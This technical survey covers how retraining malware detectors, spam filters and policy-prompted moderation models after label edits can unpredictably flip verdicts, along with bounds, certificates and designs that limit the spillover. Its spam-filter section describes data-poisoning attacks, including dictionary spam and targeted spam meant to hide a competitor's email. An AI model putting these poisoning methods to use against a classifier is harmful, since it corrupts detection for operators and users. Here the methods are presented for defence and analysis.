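Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, measured negative flips in detectors that learn from each new batch of apps with little or no access to the old ones. They tested five updating methods on three datasets, using linear support vector machines and neural networks. After an update, the new model misclassified up to 3% to 6% of the malware the previous model had classified correctly. This happened even with methods designed to preserve old knowledge, because they protect average performance rather than the classification of each app.

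Ghiani and colleagues say old malware still matters because a few Android families dominate for years and attackers reuse their code with small changes that get it past a blocklist. The figures come from step-by-step updates, so full retraining on all the data may lose fewer detections.

Published detection rates can sometimes limit how many detections an update could have lost. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compares a malware detector that never changes with one retrained every month. On files from February 2020, the unchanged detector caught 98.6% of malware and the retrained one caught 95.9%, so at least 2.7% of that month's malware was caught by the unchanged detector but missed by the retrained one. However, the retrained detector raised only 300 false alarms per million benign files, compared with 6,200 for the unchanged one, and many operators would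 accept that exchange. In July, the retrained detector caught 99.5% of malware and the unchanged one caught 96.2%, so the retrained detector can have missed at most 0.5% of that month's malware that the unchanged one caught.

Ghiani and colleagues also tried to prevent negative flips by adding a penalty to the training loss. The penalty grows with the squared distance between the old and new models' outputs on each training instance, and it is weighted more heavily on instances the old model got right. It reduced negative flips by up to half, and detection stayed competitive in most cases. However, the method can also apply a base weight to every instance, including those the operator has just relabelled. Unless the operator sets that weight to zero, the penalty works against the corrections the update is supposed to make.

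*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in image classifiers that learn new classes. Protecting the old classes' margins prevents flips, but the model may learn the new classes less well. An operator whose detector also names malware families would face the same trade-off whenever a new family appeared.

### Testing one message at a time

Researchers experimented with trial retraining on single instances long before this work. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. They sent it emails containing tens of thousands of common words. Users would correctly label these emails as spam, and the filter would then treat the words as signs of spam. When such emails made up 1% of the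 training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

The Reject On Negative Impact defence tests each message before the filter learns from it. The program draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random, trains one filter with the candidate message and one without it, and compares their errors. It repeats this five times and rejects the candidate if adding it causes too many extra errors on average. Every attack message caused the filter to misjudge an average of at least 6.8 more legitimate messages, while none of 120 ordinary spam messages caused more than 4.4 extra errors. A cut-off between the two values caught every attack message and rejected none of the ordinary spam.

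These numbers are large because the training sets were tiny. Only about 25 of the 50 test messages were legitimate, so training on a single ordinary spam message could stop the filter from classifying a sixth of them correctly. The same message would have a far smaller effect on a filter trained on thousands of messages. The procedure can therefore identify unusually harmful messages, but it does not estimate how the operator's own filter will respond.

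*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) replaced the fixed cut-off with one based on messages from the existing training set. The program measures how each message changes the number of correct verdicts, separately for spam and legitimate mail. It rejects a candidate whose effect is more than three standard deviations below the median.

An operator who applied this test to corrections could reject good corrections. The first labelled example of a new attack can't improve verdicts on old test messages, so the test measures any harm the example does to those verdicts but none of its benefits.

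### What a trial can miss

Reject On Negative Impact failed against a more selective attack. Suppose a company wants to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid. It sends the customer spam that mentions the competitor's name, products and staff, and the filter learns to associate those words with spam. In experiments by Nelson and colleagues, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in a target email changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. The defence failed to distinguish these attack messages from ordinary spam because the email they were meant to block was not among the test messages.

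Honest corrections can have the same kind of hidden effect. In the Hidost experiment, false alarms appeared only on a further set of benign files. Testing a larger sample lowers the rate of change that could go undetected, but only slowly. If retraining changes the verdict on none of 3,000 randomly chosen benign files, the true rate of change could still be as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence, which would mean 1,000 new false alarms a day on a network that handles a million benign files daily. This calculation assumes that future files resemble the sample, which attackers can make untrue as soon as they start adapting to the new model.

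Trial retraining on a whole batch of edits does not show which edit caused a bad result, and interactions between edits can make the cause hard to trace.

Choosing test items carefully makes up for some of these limits. In *You Are the Only Possible Oracle*, Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014) looked for ways to find a text classifier's errors with only 5 to 25 checks. Checking the items the classifier was least confident about usually worked best. One support vector machine misclassified 3.5% of all news stories, but 63% of those chosen this way. In a study with 48 people, participants who had ten minutes to check 200 messages found an average of 12.2 of about 30 errors when the program marked low-confidence verdicts, and 6.5 without help.

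Testing only low-confidence items misses errors that the classifier makes confidently. Items that differed most from the training set usually revealed more of these errors. An operator could include both kinds of item in a trial, along with items similar to the edited instances. When Groce and colleagues added misclassified items to the training set with the correct labels and retrained, the classifier changed its labels for similar items more often than for random ones. Similar items were also about twice as likely as random ones to go from wrong to right.

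It is less clear how to pick out negative flips in advance. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested possible warning signs in language models, including low confidence and a large shift in output between versions, and found none that worked in every case. The comparison should therefore still include randomly chosen items.

### Limits on a score without retraining

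For some linear classifiers, an operator can rule out many changes in predicted class without training a new model. Okumura and colleagues derived limits on such changes for models that minimise the average loss plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, where $w$ is the list of weights and the loss is smooth and convex, as in logistic regression.

At the old weights $w_{\text{old}}$, the old total has zero slope. The slope of the new total at that point, $d$, therefore comes entirely from the edits. Convexity and regularisation together require the new weights to satisfy

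$$(w_{\text{new}}-w_{\text{old}})^{T}d+\lambda\,\lVert w_{\text{new}}-w_{\text{old}}\rVert^2\le 0.$$

This inequality describes a ball with diameter $\lVert d\rVert/\lambda$ whose surface passes through the old weights. The new weights lie in this ball, so an item's new score must fall between the lowest and highest scores that weights in the ball can give it. If both of these scores are on the same side of the threshold, the operator knows the new verdict.

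For one file $x$ relabelled from benign to malicious in logistic regression, the formula becomes simple. With $n$ training files, the score of an item $x_t$ changes by an amount between

$$\frac{x_t^{T}x-\lVert x_t\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert}{2\lambda n}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{x_t^{T}x+\lVert x_t\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert}{2\lambda n}.$$

Suppose there are 10,000 training files, $\lambda$ is 0.01, the threshold is 0, and each file has 50 features out of a long list of possible ones. The limits are then as follows:

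| File | Features shared with the relabelled file | Old score | Limits on the new score | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The relabelled file | 50 | −2 | −2 to −1.5 | benign |
| A similar file | 20 | −0.5 | −0.65 to −0.15 | benign |
| Another similar file | 20 | −0.2 | −0.35 to 0.15 | unknown |
| An unrelated file | 0 | 0.3 | 0.05 to 0.55 | malicious |

The first row shows that the correction is certain to fail, so the operator can give the label more weight or look for related files to relabel before retraining. The limits depend heavily on regularisation. If $\lambda$ were 0.0001, the relabelled file's score could rise by up to 50, a limit too loose to be useful.

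Okumura and colleagues tested the limits with logistic regression on four public datasets. In most tests, they added and removed up to 1% of the training instances. The limits determined the verdicts on 92.6% to 100% of test items, and the lowest figure came from a small training set with weak regularisation. On the largest dataset, which had more than 8 million training instances, the limits determined 99.9% of verdicts in 0.35 seconds after a 1% change, while updating the model took 167 seconds.

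These percentages look better than they are, because most items in a typical test set are far from the threshold. The old weights lie on the surface of the ball, so an item's old score is always within its limits. If both limits give the same verdict, it must be the old verdict. The method can therefore prove that a verdict will stay the same but can never predict that it will change, and every successful correction falls into the "unknown" group.

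The operator can settle the remaining items by starting to retrain and stopping early. Okumura and colleagues give a second formula that calculates limits from the partly trained weights. These limits narrow to a single value as training converges, and they can confirm either that a verdict has changed or that it has not.

Zhou and colleagues cut the ball with a plane and keep only one side. After changes to 10% of the data, their limits on the weights were about 3 to 14 times narrower than those from the full ball. For support vector machines, the two methods barely differed when edits affected less than 0.1% of the data, which is the more usual case for an operator. The narrower limits are approximate, not guaranteed, because one step of the derivation treats the slope of each instance's loss as the same at two different points.

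### Guarantees that cover every small set of edits

The limits above apply to edits that the operator has already chosen. A certificate is stronger because it guarantees that no set of up to $k$ edits can change a particular verdict. The ball gives a simple certificate. In the example, if no file has more than 50 features, one relabelling can move a score by at most 0.5, so a file with a score of $-2$ will stay benign after any three relabellings.

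Another certificate works with any learning method, including decision trees and neural networks. The operator divides the training set into many groups and trains a separate model on each. To classify a file, every model votes, and the majority decides. The guarantee follows in a few steps:

1. Each training instance belongs to one group, so adding, removing or relabelling it affects one model.
2. That model casts one vote, so $k$ edits can change at most $k$ votes.
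3. A changed vote takes one from the winning verdict and gives one to the other, which reduces the lead by two.
4. If the lead is more than $2k$ votes, the verdict can't change.

Suppose 71 of 101 models classify a file as malicious and the other 30 as benign. The majority verdict is safe against any 20 edits, because even if every edit changed a vote, the result would be 51 to 50. With 21 edits, it could be 50 to 51. If the operator blocks a file only when at least 60 models classify it as malicious, to reduce false alarms, the decision to block this file is safe against any 11 edits.

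The argument requires the groups to be fully separate. The program has to assign each file to a group by the file's own contents, for example with a hash, so that deleting one file does not move others. It must also fix each model's random choices, and it can't reset the threshold or choose features using the whole training set. Relabelling a file must leave it in the same group, or one edit could change two votes.

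Each model learns from only about 1% of the data, which makes rare threats harder to detect. If a new family has only 30 labelled files, at most 30 of the 101 models will train on any of them. Unless some of the other 71 flag the family based on other training data, it cannot get the 51 votes it needs. Using fewer groups would give each model more data but lower the largest possible $k$, which is 50 for a unanimous vote of 101 models and 5 for a unanimous vote of 11.

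Ordinary maintenance can also exceed these limits. A day with 80 reviews is well beyond a certificate for 20 edits. But once the operator knows which files the edits concern, only the models for the affected groups can change. Eighty random edits would fall into about 55 of the 101 groups, so the operator could retrain those models and keep the rest.

Randomised smoothing gives a certificate for relabelling alone. The program makes many copies of the training set, flips each label in each copy with probability $q$, trains a model on every copy and takes a majority vote. Any particular pattern of noisy labels could have come from the original labels or from the edited ones. Relabelling $k$ instances changes the probability of the pattern by a factor of at most $\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^k$. If a share $u$ of all possible runs would disagree with the verdict, the verdict is safe as long as

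$$u\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^{k}<\frac12.$$

If the program trains 1,000 models and they all agree, the operator can be 99.9% confident that $u$ is below 0.7%. With 40% of labels flipped, this certifies the verdict against any 10 relabellings, but with 10% flipped, it certifies the verdict against only one relabelling.

More noise therefore strengthens the guarantee but gives each model worse training data. If a family has five labelled files and the program flips 40% of labels, most of that family's labels will be wrong in about a third of the copies. The thousands of training runs are practical for a least-squares model, because computing each new set of scores takes one multiplication by the hat matrix, but not for a network that takes days to train.

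*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) presents a method for certifying the verdicts of models trained by gradient descent, such as neural networks, without changing the model or the training procedure. The method calculates a region that must contain the final parameters, whichever instances and labels an attacker changes, up to a given number. If every set of parameters in the region gives a file the same verdict, the method certifies that verdict. It never certifies a verdict that the attacker could change, but it may fail to certify one that the attacker couldn't. The calculation for each training step has to cover every set of parameters that the previous steps could have produced, so the region can become too large to be useful in a long training run.

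Five mislabelled apps were enough to make the Android detectors flag TikTok as malware. If a partitioned detector had classified TikTok as benign by more than ten votes, a certificate would have guaranteed that no five edits could change the verdict. But the guarantee also applies when the verdict is wrong and the new labels are correct. If 71 of the 101 models classify a malicious file as benign, relabelling that file changes at most one vote, and the operator will need at least 21 edits to get the file detected.

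## Classifiers built to respond more predictably

Trial runs and certificates apply to a classifier as it is, but an operator can also choose a design with a simpler response. These designs differ in which of four things the operator can foresee: whether the classifier will give the edited item its assigned label, which way other scores will move, how far the effect will reach, and whether a second training run would give the same result.

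### Exact lists around a learner

The "wrapped" algorithm in Baqazi's slides surrounds the learned model with a blocklist and an allowlist. The program looks up each file's hash and runs the model only if the file is on neither list. The operator can therefore foresee all four things for a listed file.

The wrapper also separates fixing one file's verdict from teaching the model about similar files, which relabelling combines. Listing a file fixes the verdict on that file alone. If the operator also adds it to the training set, verdicts on other files may change in unintended ways, but the listed file keeps its verdict whatever the model learns.

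Lists cannot keep up with new malware because their entries do not generalise to other files. *Large scale identification of malicious singleton files* cites a figure of nearly 1 million malicious files detected per day, and an analyst with time for 80 reviews could list only 80 of them. A blocklist entry has no effect if the file never appears again. A mistaken allowlist entry is worse, because it overrides the model even after the model has learned to recognise the file as malware.

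An override can generalise if it is learned. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) leaves a content classifier unchanged and trains two small probes on its internal state, one to find wrong "safe" verdicts and one to find wrong "unsafe" verdicts. Reversing the verdicts the probes flagged brought all three classifiers tested closer to the operator's policy. But the probes learn from labelled examples, so a new label can change their output on unrelated items too.

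### Heavier weights on chosen instances

Giving an instance a weight of 10 has the same effect on the training loss as adding nine more copies of it. Enough weight will usually secure the label of the edited item, but it increases spillover as well. In the five-file example, relabelling only the file with 3 suspicious calls failed, because its score stayed below the threshold of 0. These are the scores after the same relabelling with heavier weights:

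| Calls in the file | Weight 1 | Weight 3 | Weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −0.8 | −0.63 | −0.46 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.25 | 0.08 |
| 3 (relabelled) | −0.4 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 1.16 |

A weight of 3 is enough to correct the relabelled file, which crosses the threshold at 2.3. A weight of 10 also produces a false alarm on the benign file with 2 calls. The file with 4 calls crosses the threshold earlier, at a weight of 1.4. This happens to be correct, because the file is malware, but the operator had not labelled it yet.

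In least squares, a heavier weight multiplies every item's response by the same factor, which is 1.875 for a weight of 3. No choice of weight can therefore strengthen the correction without strengthening its side effects. The weight needed to correct a file with a score of $-1$ and leverage $h$ is

$$w > \frac{1-h}{h}.$$

This comes to about 770 at a leverage of 0.0013, the average in the earlier example of a detector trained on two million files. A support vector machine also needs a heavier weight when the cap $C$ is what limits a correction.

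Weighting makes a reviewer's mistakes more harmful. One wrongly labelled file with a weight of 10 has the same effect as ten exact copies, and five near-copies were enough to make Android detectors flag TikTok. If two similar files have heavy weights and opposite labels, they largely cancel each other out, and one of them may still get the wrong verdict.

### One classifier per family

Kantchelian and colleagues' 2013 work also dealt with isolation. Baqazi's slides list two ways to train a separate classifier for each malware family. "One-vs-all" training teaches each classifier to separate its family from everything else, including other malware, while "one-vs-good" training teaches it to separate the family only from benign files. The simplest way to combine the results is to call a file malicious if any family's classifier flags it.

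Suppose each classifier scores a packed file by the share of packed training files that belong to its family, with a threshold of 0.5. The training set has 30 packed trojans and 20 packed benign files, so the trojan classifier gives packed files a score of 0.6 and flags them. The operator then adds 25 packed ransomware files.

With one-vs-all training, the new files count as evidence against the trojan family, so the trojan score falls to 30/75, or 0.40. The ransomware score is 25/75, or 0.33. Neither classifier flags packed files any more, although 55 of the 75 in the training set are malicious. With one-vs-good training, the trojan classifier isn't trained on the ransomware, so its score stays at 0.6. The ransomware classifier gives 25/45, or 0.56, and also flags packed files.

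One-vs-good training therefore gives isolation when the operator adds malware. Other edits can reach further, depending on which classifiers have to retrain:

| Edit | One-vs-all | One-vs-good |
|---|---|---|
| Add a ransomware file | every classifier | ransomware only |
| Add a benign file | every classifier | every classifier |
| Relabel a ransomware file as a trojan | ransomware and trojan | ransomware and trojan |
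| Relabel a benign file as ransomware | ransomware only | every classifier |

All the one-vs-good classifiers share one set of benign files, so correcting a false alarm affects every family. If the operator adds 15 packed accounting programs to the benign set, the trojan score falls to 30/65 and the ransomware score to 25/60, and the detector no longer detects either family. One precaution is to add a benign file only to the training sets of the classifiers that flagged it.

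The last row of the table reverses the usual advantage. When a supposedly benign training file turns out to be ransomware, it stays a negative example for the one-vs-all trojan classifier but must be removed from the one-vs-good trojan classifier's training set. Removing this single wrong example probably disturbs the classifier only mildly.

Isolation also protects less than an operator might expect. Trojans that the trojan classifier detects will still be detected after the ransomware classifier is retrained, but a trojan that only the ransomware classifier caught may be missed. Any retrained classifier may also start to flag benign files. Isolation does not guarantee that an edited ransomware file gets its assigned label. It does remove run-to-run variation for the other families, because their classifiers do not need retraining.

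False alarms add up across families. With 100 classifiers and an overall target of 0.1%, each can have a false positive rate of only about 0.001%, and measuring a rate that low takes hundreds of thousands of benign files. Each classifier also needs its own fixed limit on false positives. If the operator resets all the thresholds together to meet the overall target, extra false alarms from one family's classifier will lower detection for the other families.

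The design depends on sorting malware into families correctly. Chow et al. (2023) suspected that families are one of the causes of drift in Android malware. If so, it would help to have classifiers that an operator can update one family at a time. But families are not always uniform. *On temporal population drift in malware families* compared samples from six families with early members of the same family. Similarity stayed in distinct flat bands instead of falling steadily over time, perhaps because some families contain subfamilies that evolve separately. An edit meant for one subfamily could then change the detection of another. The design also has no classifier for a family that nobody has labelled yet.

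### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training set and classifies an item by a vote among the $k$ most similar training instances. Let $y_i$ be 1 for a malicious instance and 0 for a benign one, and let $N_k(x)$ be the $k$ nearest neighbours of $x$. The score is

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in N_k(x)} y_i.$$

Relabelling an instance as malicious can never turn another item's verdict benign:

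1. Distances depend on features, not labels, so every item keeps the same neighbours after the relabelling.
2. If the relabelled instance is among an item's neighbours, the item's score rises by $1/k$.
3. Otherwise the item's score does not change.
4. No score falls, so with a fixed threshold no verdict can go from malicious to benign.

Adding a malicious instance also never lowers the score, because it can only push out the most distant neighbour and replace that neighbour's vote with a malicious one. The effects of several relabellings on the score add up exactly.

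The effect is also local. Each of the $n$ training instances has $k$ neighbours, so an average instance is a neighbour of $k$ others. Some are neighbours of many more, but before anyone edits a label, the operator can list exactly which scores will change by searching for every recent file that has the instance among its neighbours.

Whether the classifier gives the edited instance its own label depends on $k$. With $k=1$ it always does, unless an identical file has a different label, but wrong labels then take effect in the same way. With $k=5$ the instance has only one of five votes, so if it is labelled malicious, two of its other four neighbours must be too for the classifier to call it malicious. Weighting each vote by the inverse of the distance would let an exact match decide the verdict, and the argument above would still hold.

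The guarantee holds only if there are two labels and the operator does not use the labels to learn the distance, since relabelling could otherwise change an item's neighbours. With three labels, suppose 16 neighbours vote 6 for "safe", 7 for "medium risk" and 3 for "high risk", and the largest group wins. If the operator raises two of the medium-risk labels to high risk, the votes become 6, 5 and 5, and the verdict changes from "medium risk" to "safe". A malware detector that also names families can avoid this by counting malicious votes against benign ones before choosing the family.

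Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, use this kind of vote in a content moderation system they built for the social network Xiaohongshu. The system stores 40,000 labelled posts and classifies each new one by a vote of up to 16 neighbours, counting only those that are similar enough. If none is, a person decides. Moderators adapt the system to a new policy by relabelling stored posts, without retraining.

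Lu and colleagues tested it on posts about conflict between men and women, with four risk levels, and then introduced a policy change that altered the labels of 20% of the posts. These are the averages over the four levels:

| Method | Precision and recall, original policy | Precision and recall, new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour vote | 84.6%, 83.9% | 82.9%, 82.8% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 77.2%, 76.6% | 65.1%, 65.6% |
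| Language model given the policy in words | 49.8%, 49.8% | 45.9%, 46.1% |

Neighbour voting can evidently be accurate. The comparison after the policy change is less informative, because the fine-tuned model's drop was probably caused by training on the old labels, and retraining it on the new ones might have closed much of the gap.

The accuracy also depended on a large neural network that does not take part in the vote. Lu and colleagues trained it on 100,000 annotated posts to extract the main claim and the risky phrases from each post, then measured similarity between these extracts. In a simpler test with two labels, precision and recall were around 86% with the extracts but about 67% with the original posts. When a general-purpose language model, GPT-6.1-sol, wrote the extracts instead, the five nearest neighbours changed between runs for 11.6% of safe posts, whereas the specialised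 network gave the same five every time. If the operator retrains that network, every distance changes and the guarantee no longer covers the update.

Malware detectors would face the same problem with distance. An unscaled file size in bytes would outweigh thousands of yes-or-no features, and attackers can add padding to move a file away from related ones. Storing 2,568 features for each of two million files takes about 20 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and the detector has to search this data for every verdict. Faster approximate searches sometimes miss a true neighbour, and rebuilding their index after an addition can change which neighbours they miss.

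Duplicates weaken corrections here, as they do in linear models. If 20 identical files have the wrong label, relabelling one still leaves at least 15 of the 16 votes wrong. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend keeping stored cases distinct.

### Naive Bayes moves in both directions

Naive Bayes is at least as simple as nearest neighbours, but adding a correctly labelled message can weaken the link between that label and words the message lacks, as the "goalie" example showed. If 5 of a filter's 10 spam messages contain "invoice", adding another spam message without the word lowers the word's share from 0.50 to 5/11, or about 0.45.

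The extra message also raises the overall odds of spam by a factor of 11/10. For a message in which "invoice" is the only known word, the two changes cancel exactly. If a message contains $m$ words with the same history, and the filter ignores absent words, the correct label multiplies its odds of being spam by

$$\left(\frac{10}{11}\right)^{m-1}.$$

With five such words, the factor is 0.68. A message with odds of 1.3 to 1 in favour of spam would drop to 0.89 to 1, and the filter would let it through.

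Adding a message to the spam folder never lowers that message's own odds of being spam, because the share for each word it contains goes from $c/n$ to $(c+1)/(n+1)$. It can lower the odds for other messages, and it affects every message that contains a word from the spam folder. This happens because the classifier divides by the size of the folder, so each new message lowers the shares of the folder's other words. A nearest-neighbour vote avoids this dilution because it always divides by the same $k$.

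### Editing rules instead of labels

Some classifiers apply a written policy instead of learning the operator's policy from labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable language models that take the policy and a piece of content, reason step by step, and return a verdict. An operator can change the verdicts by editing the policy, without retraining the model, then test the edit on old items immediately and undo it by restoring the old text. These models suit messages and posts better than program files, whose malicious features are hard to describe in a few written rules.

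Rewording a policy without changing its meaning often changes verdicts, though it should not. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, tested this at Spotify with 2,115 playlist requests and GPT-4o-mini. A version of the policy with altered punctuation and a more concise version had nearly the same accuracy (0.7890 and 0.7897) but produced different verdicts on some requests.

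Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured the effect more carefully in language models that judge whether AI agents acted safely. Three annotators confirmed that each rewritten policy meant the same as the original, and repeated runs with identical wording showed how often verdicts changed by chance. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond that chance rate. For a larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, rewording changed no more verdicts than chance would, but pairs of runs on identical input still disagreed 6.3% of the time.

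Results were more encouraging for edits that do change the meaning. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. Of the 516 changes across five models, 515 went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should. An operator who loosens a whole policy can apparently predict which way verdicts will change.

Changing a single rule is less reliable. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) deleted only the rule that an item violated, which should have made the item safe. Qwen3-4B, a general model, changed its verdict 64% of the time, or 82% with step-by-step reasoning. DynaGuard-8B, which was built for the task, did so only 36% of the time. Reordering the rules lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

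Li and colleagues designed their model, LPG, to tie each verdict to particular rules. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) replaced the violated rule with its permissive opposite. LPG changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases, although it had correctly identified the position of the relevant rule more than 90% of the time.

Sadhu and colleagues also built a test that a model can't pass by reacting to suspicious-sounding content. Each set of test cases applies two rules to the same two situations. For example, keeping data for 400 days breaks a rule to delete it within 90 days but satisfies a rule to keep it for at least a year, while keeping it for 30 days satisfies the first rule and breaks the second. Fast detectors, which give a verdict without written reasoning, did little better than chance. One language model got none of the sets completely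 right when it had to answer at once, but got about three-quarters of a sample of 40 sets completely right when it could reason first.

Step-by-step reasoning therefore seems to make rule edits more dependable, but it takes more computing power. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute, and the company uses smaller classifiers to decide which content needs it. Training can also help. *SingGuard* (2026) notes that putting a new policy in the prompt does not guarantee that the model's judgments will change, and it trains the model on edited policies with labels recomputed to match.

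Operators can also change settings instead of wording. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lets them switch content categories on and off and set a sensitivity threshold for each request. If the model's scores stay the same, raising a threshold can only remove alarms, so operators can predict the direction of the change.

Trained classifiers still have an advantage where labels are plentiful. In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform the gpt-oss-safeguard models. On a test that required a correct verdict under all of several policies, the larger model was right 46.3% of the time. In Lu and colleagues' test, the fine-tuned model was more accurate after the policy change than a general model given the new policy. A specialised moderator like gpt-oss-safeguard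 might have done better than that general model.

### Isolation and generalisation

Operators accept spillover because they want a detector to recognise malware that nobody has labelled. *Measuring the speed of the Red Queen’s Race* reports that learned classifiers are good at this, at least until drift occurs. A support vector machine trained on one labelled ransomware file can detect the next variant because the files are similar. For the same reason, it can also block an accounting program packed with the same tool. The model can't distinguish the ransomware from the accounting program until the training set contains other evidence that separates them.

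Limiting the sharing therefore means that some malware is missed. Suppose a new family uses a loader, a small program that installs the rest of the malware, which 20 known families also use. Each of the 20 family classifiers recognises only the loader and gives the file a score of 0.4, below the threshold of 0.5, so the file passes. A single classifier trained on all the malware could learn that the loader is a sign of malware. Adding up the 20 scores might also catch the file, but an edit that lowered one family's score could then stop the file from being flagged, and the operator would lose isolation.

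A detector can combine both approaches by adding a classifier trained on all malware to the family classifiers and raising an alarm if any of them does. Retraining the general classifier can't remove an alarm that a family classifier raises, so known families stay isolated from one another as long as the benign set and the thresholds stay fixed. However, the detector raises the false alarms of both layers, and after an unrelated edit to the training data it can still miss variants that only the general classifier had caught.
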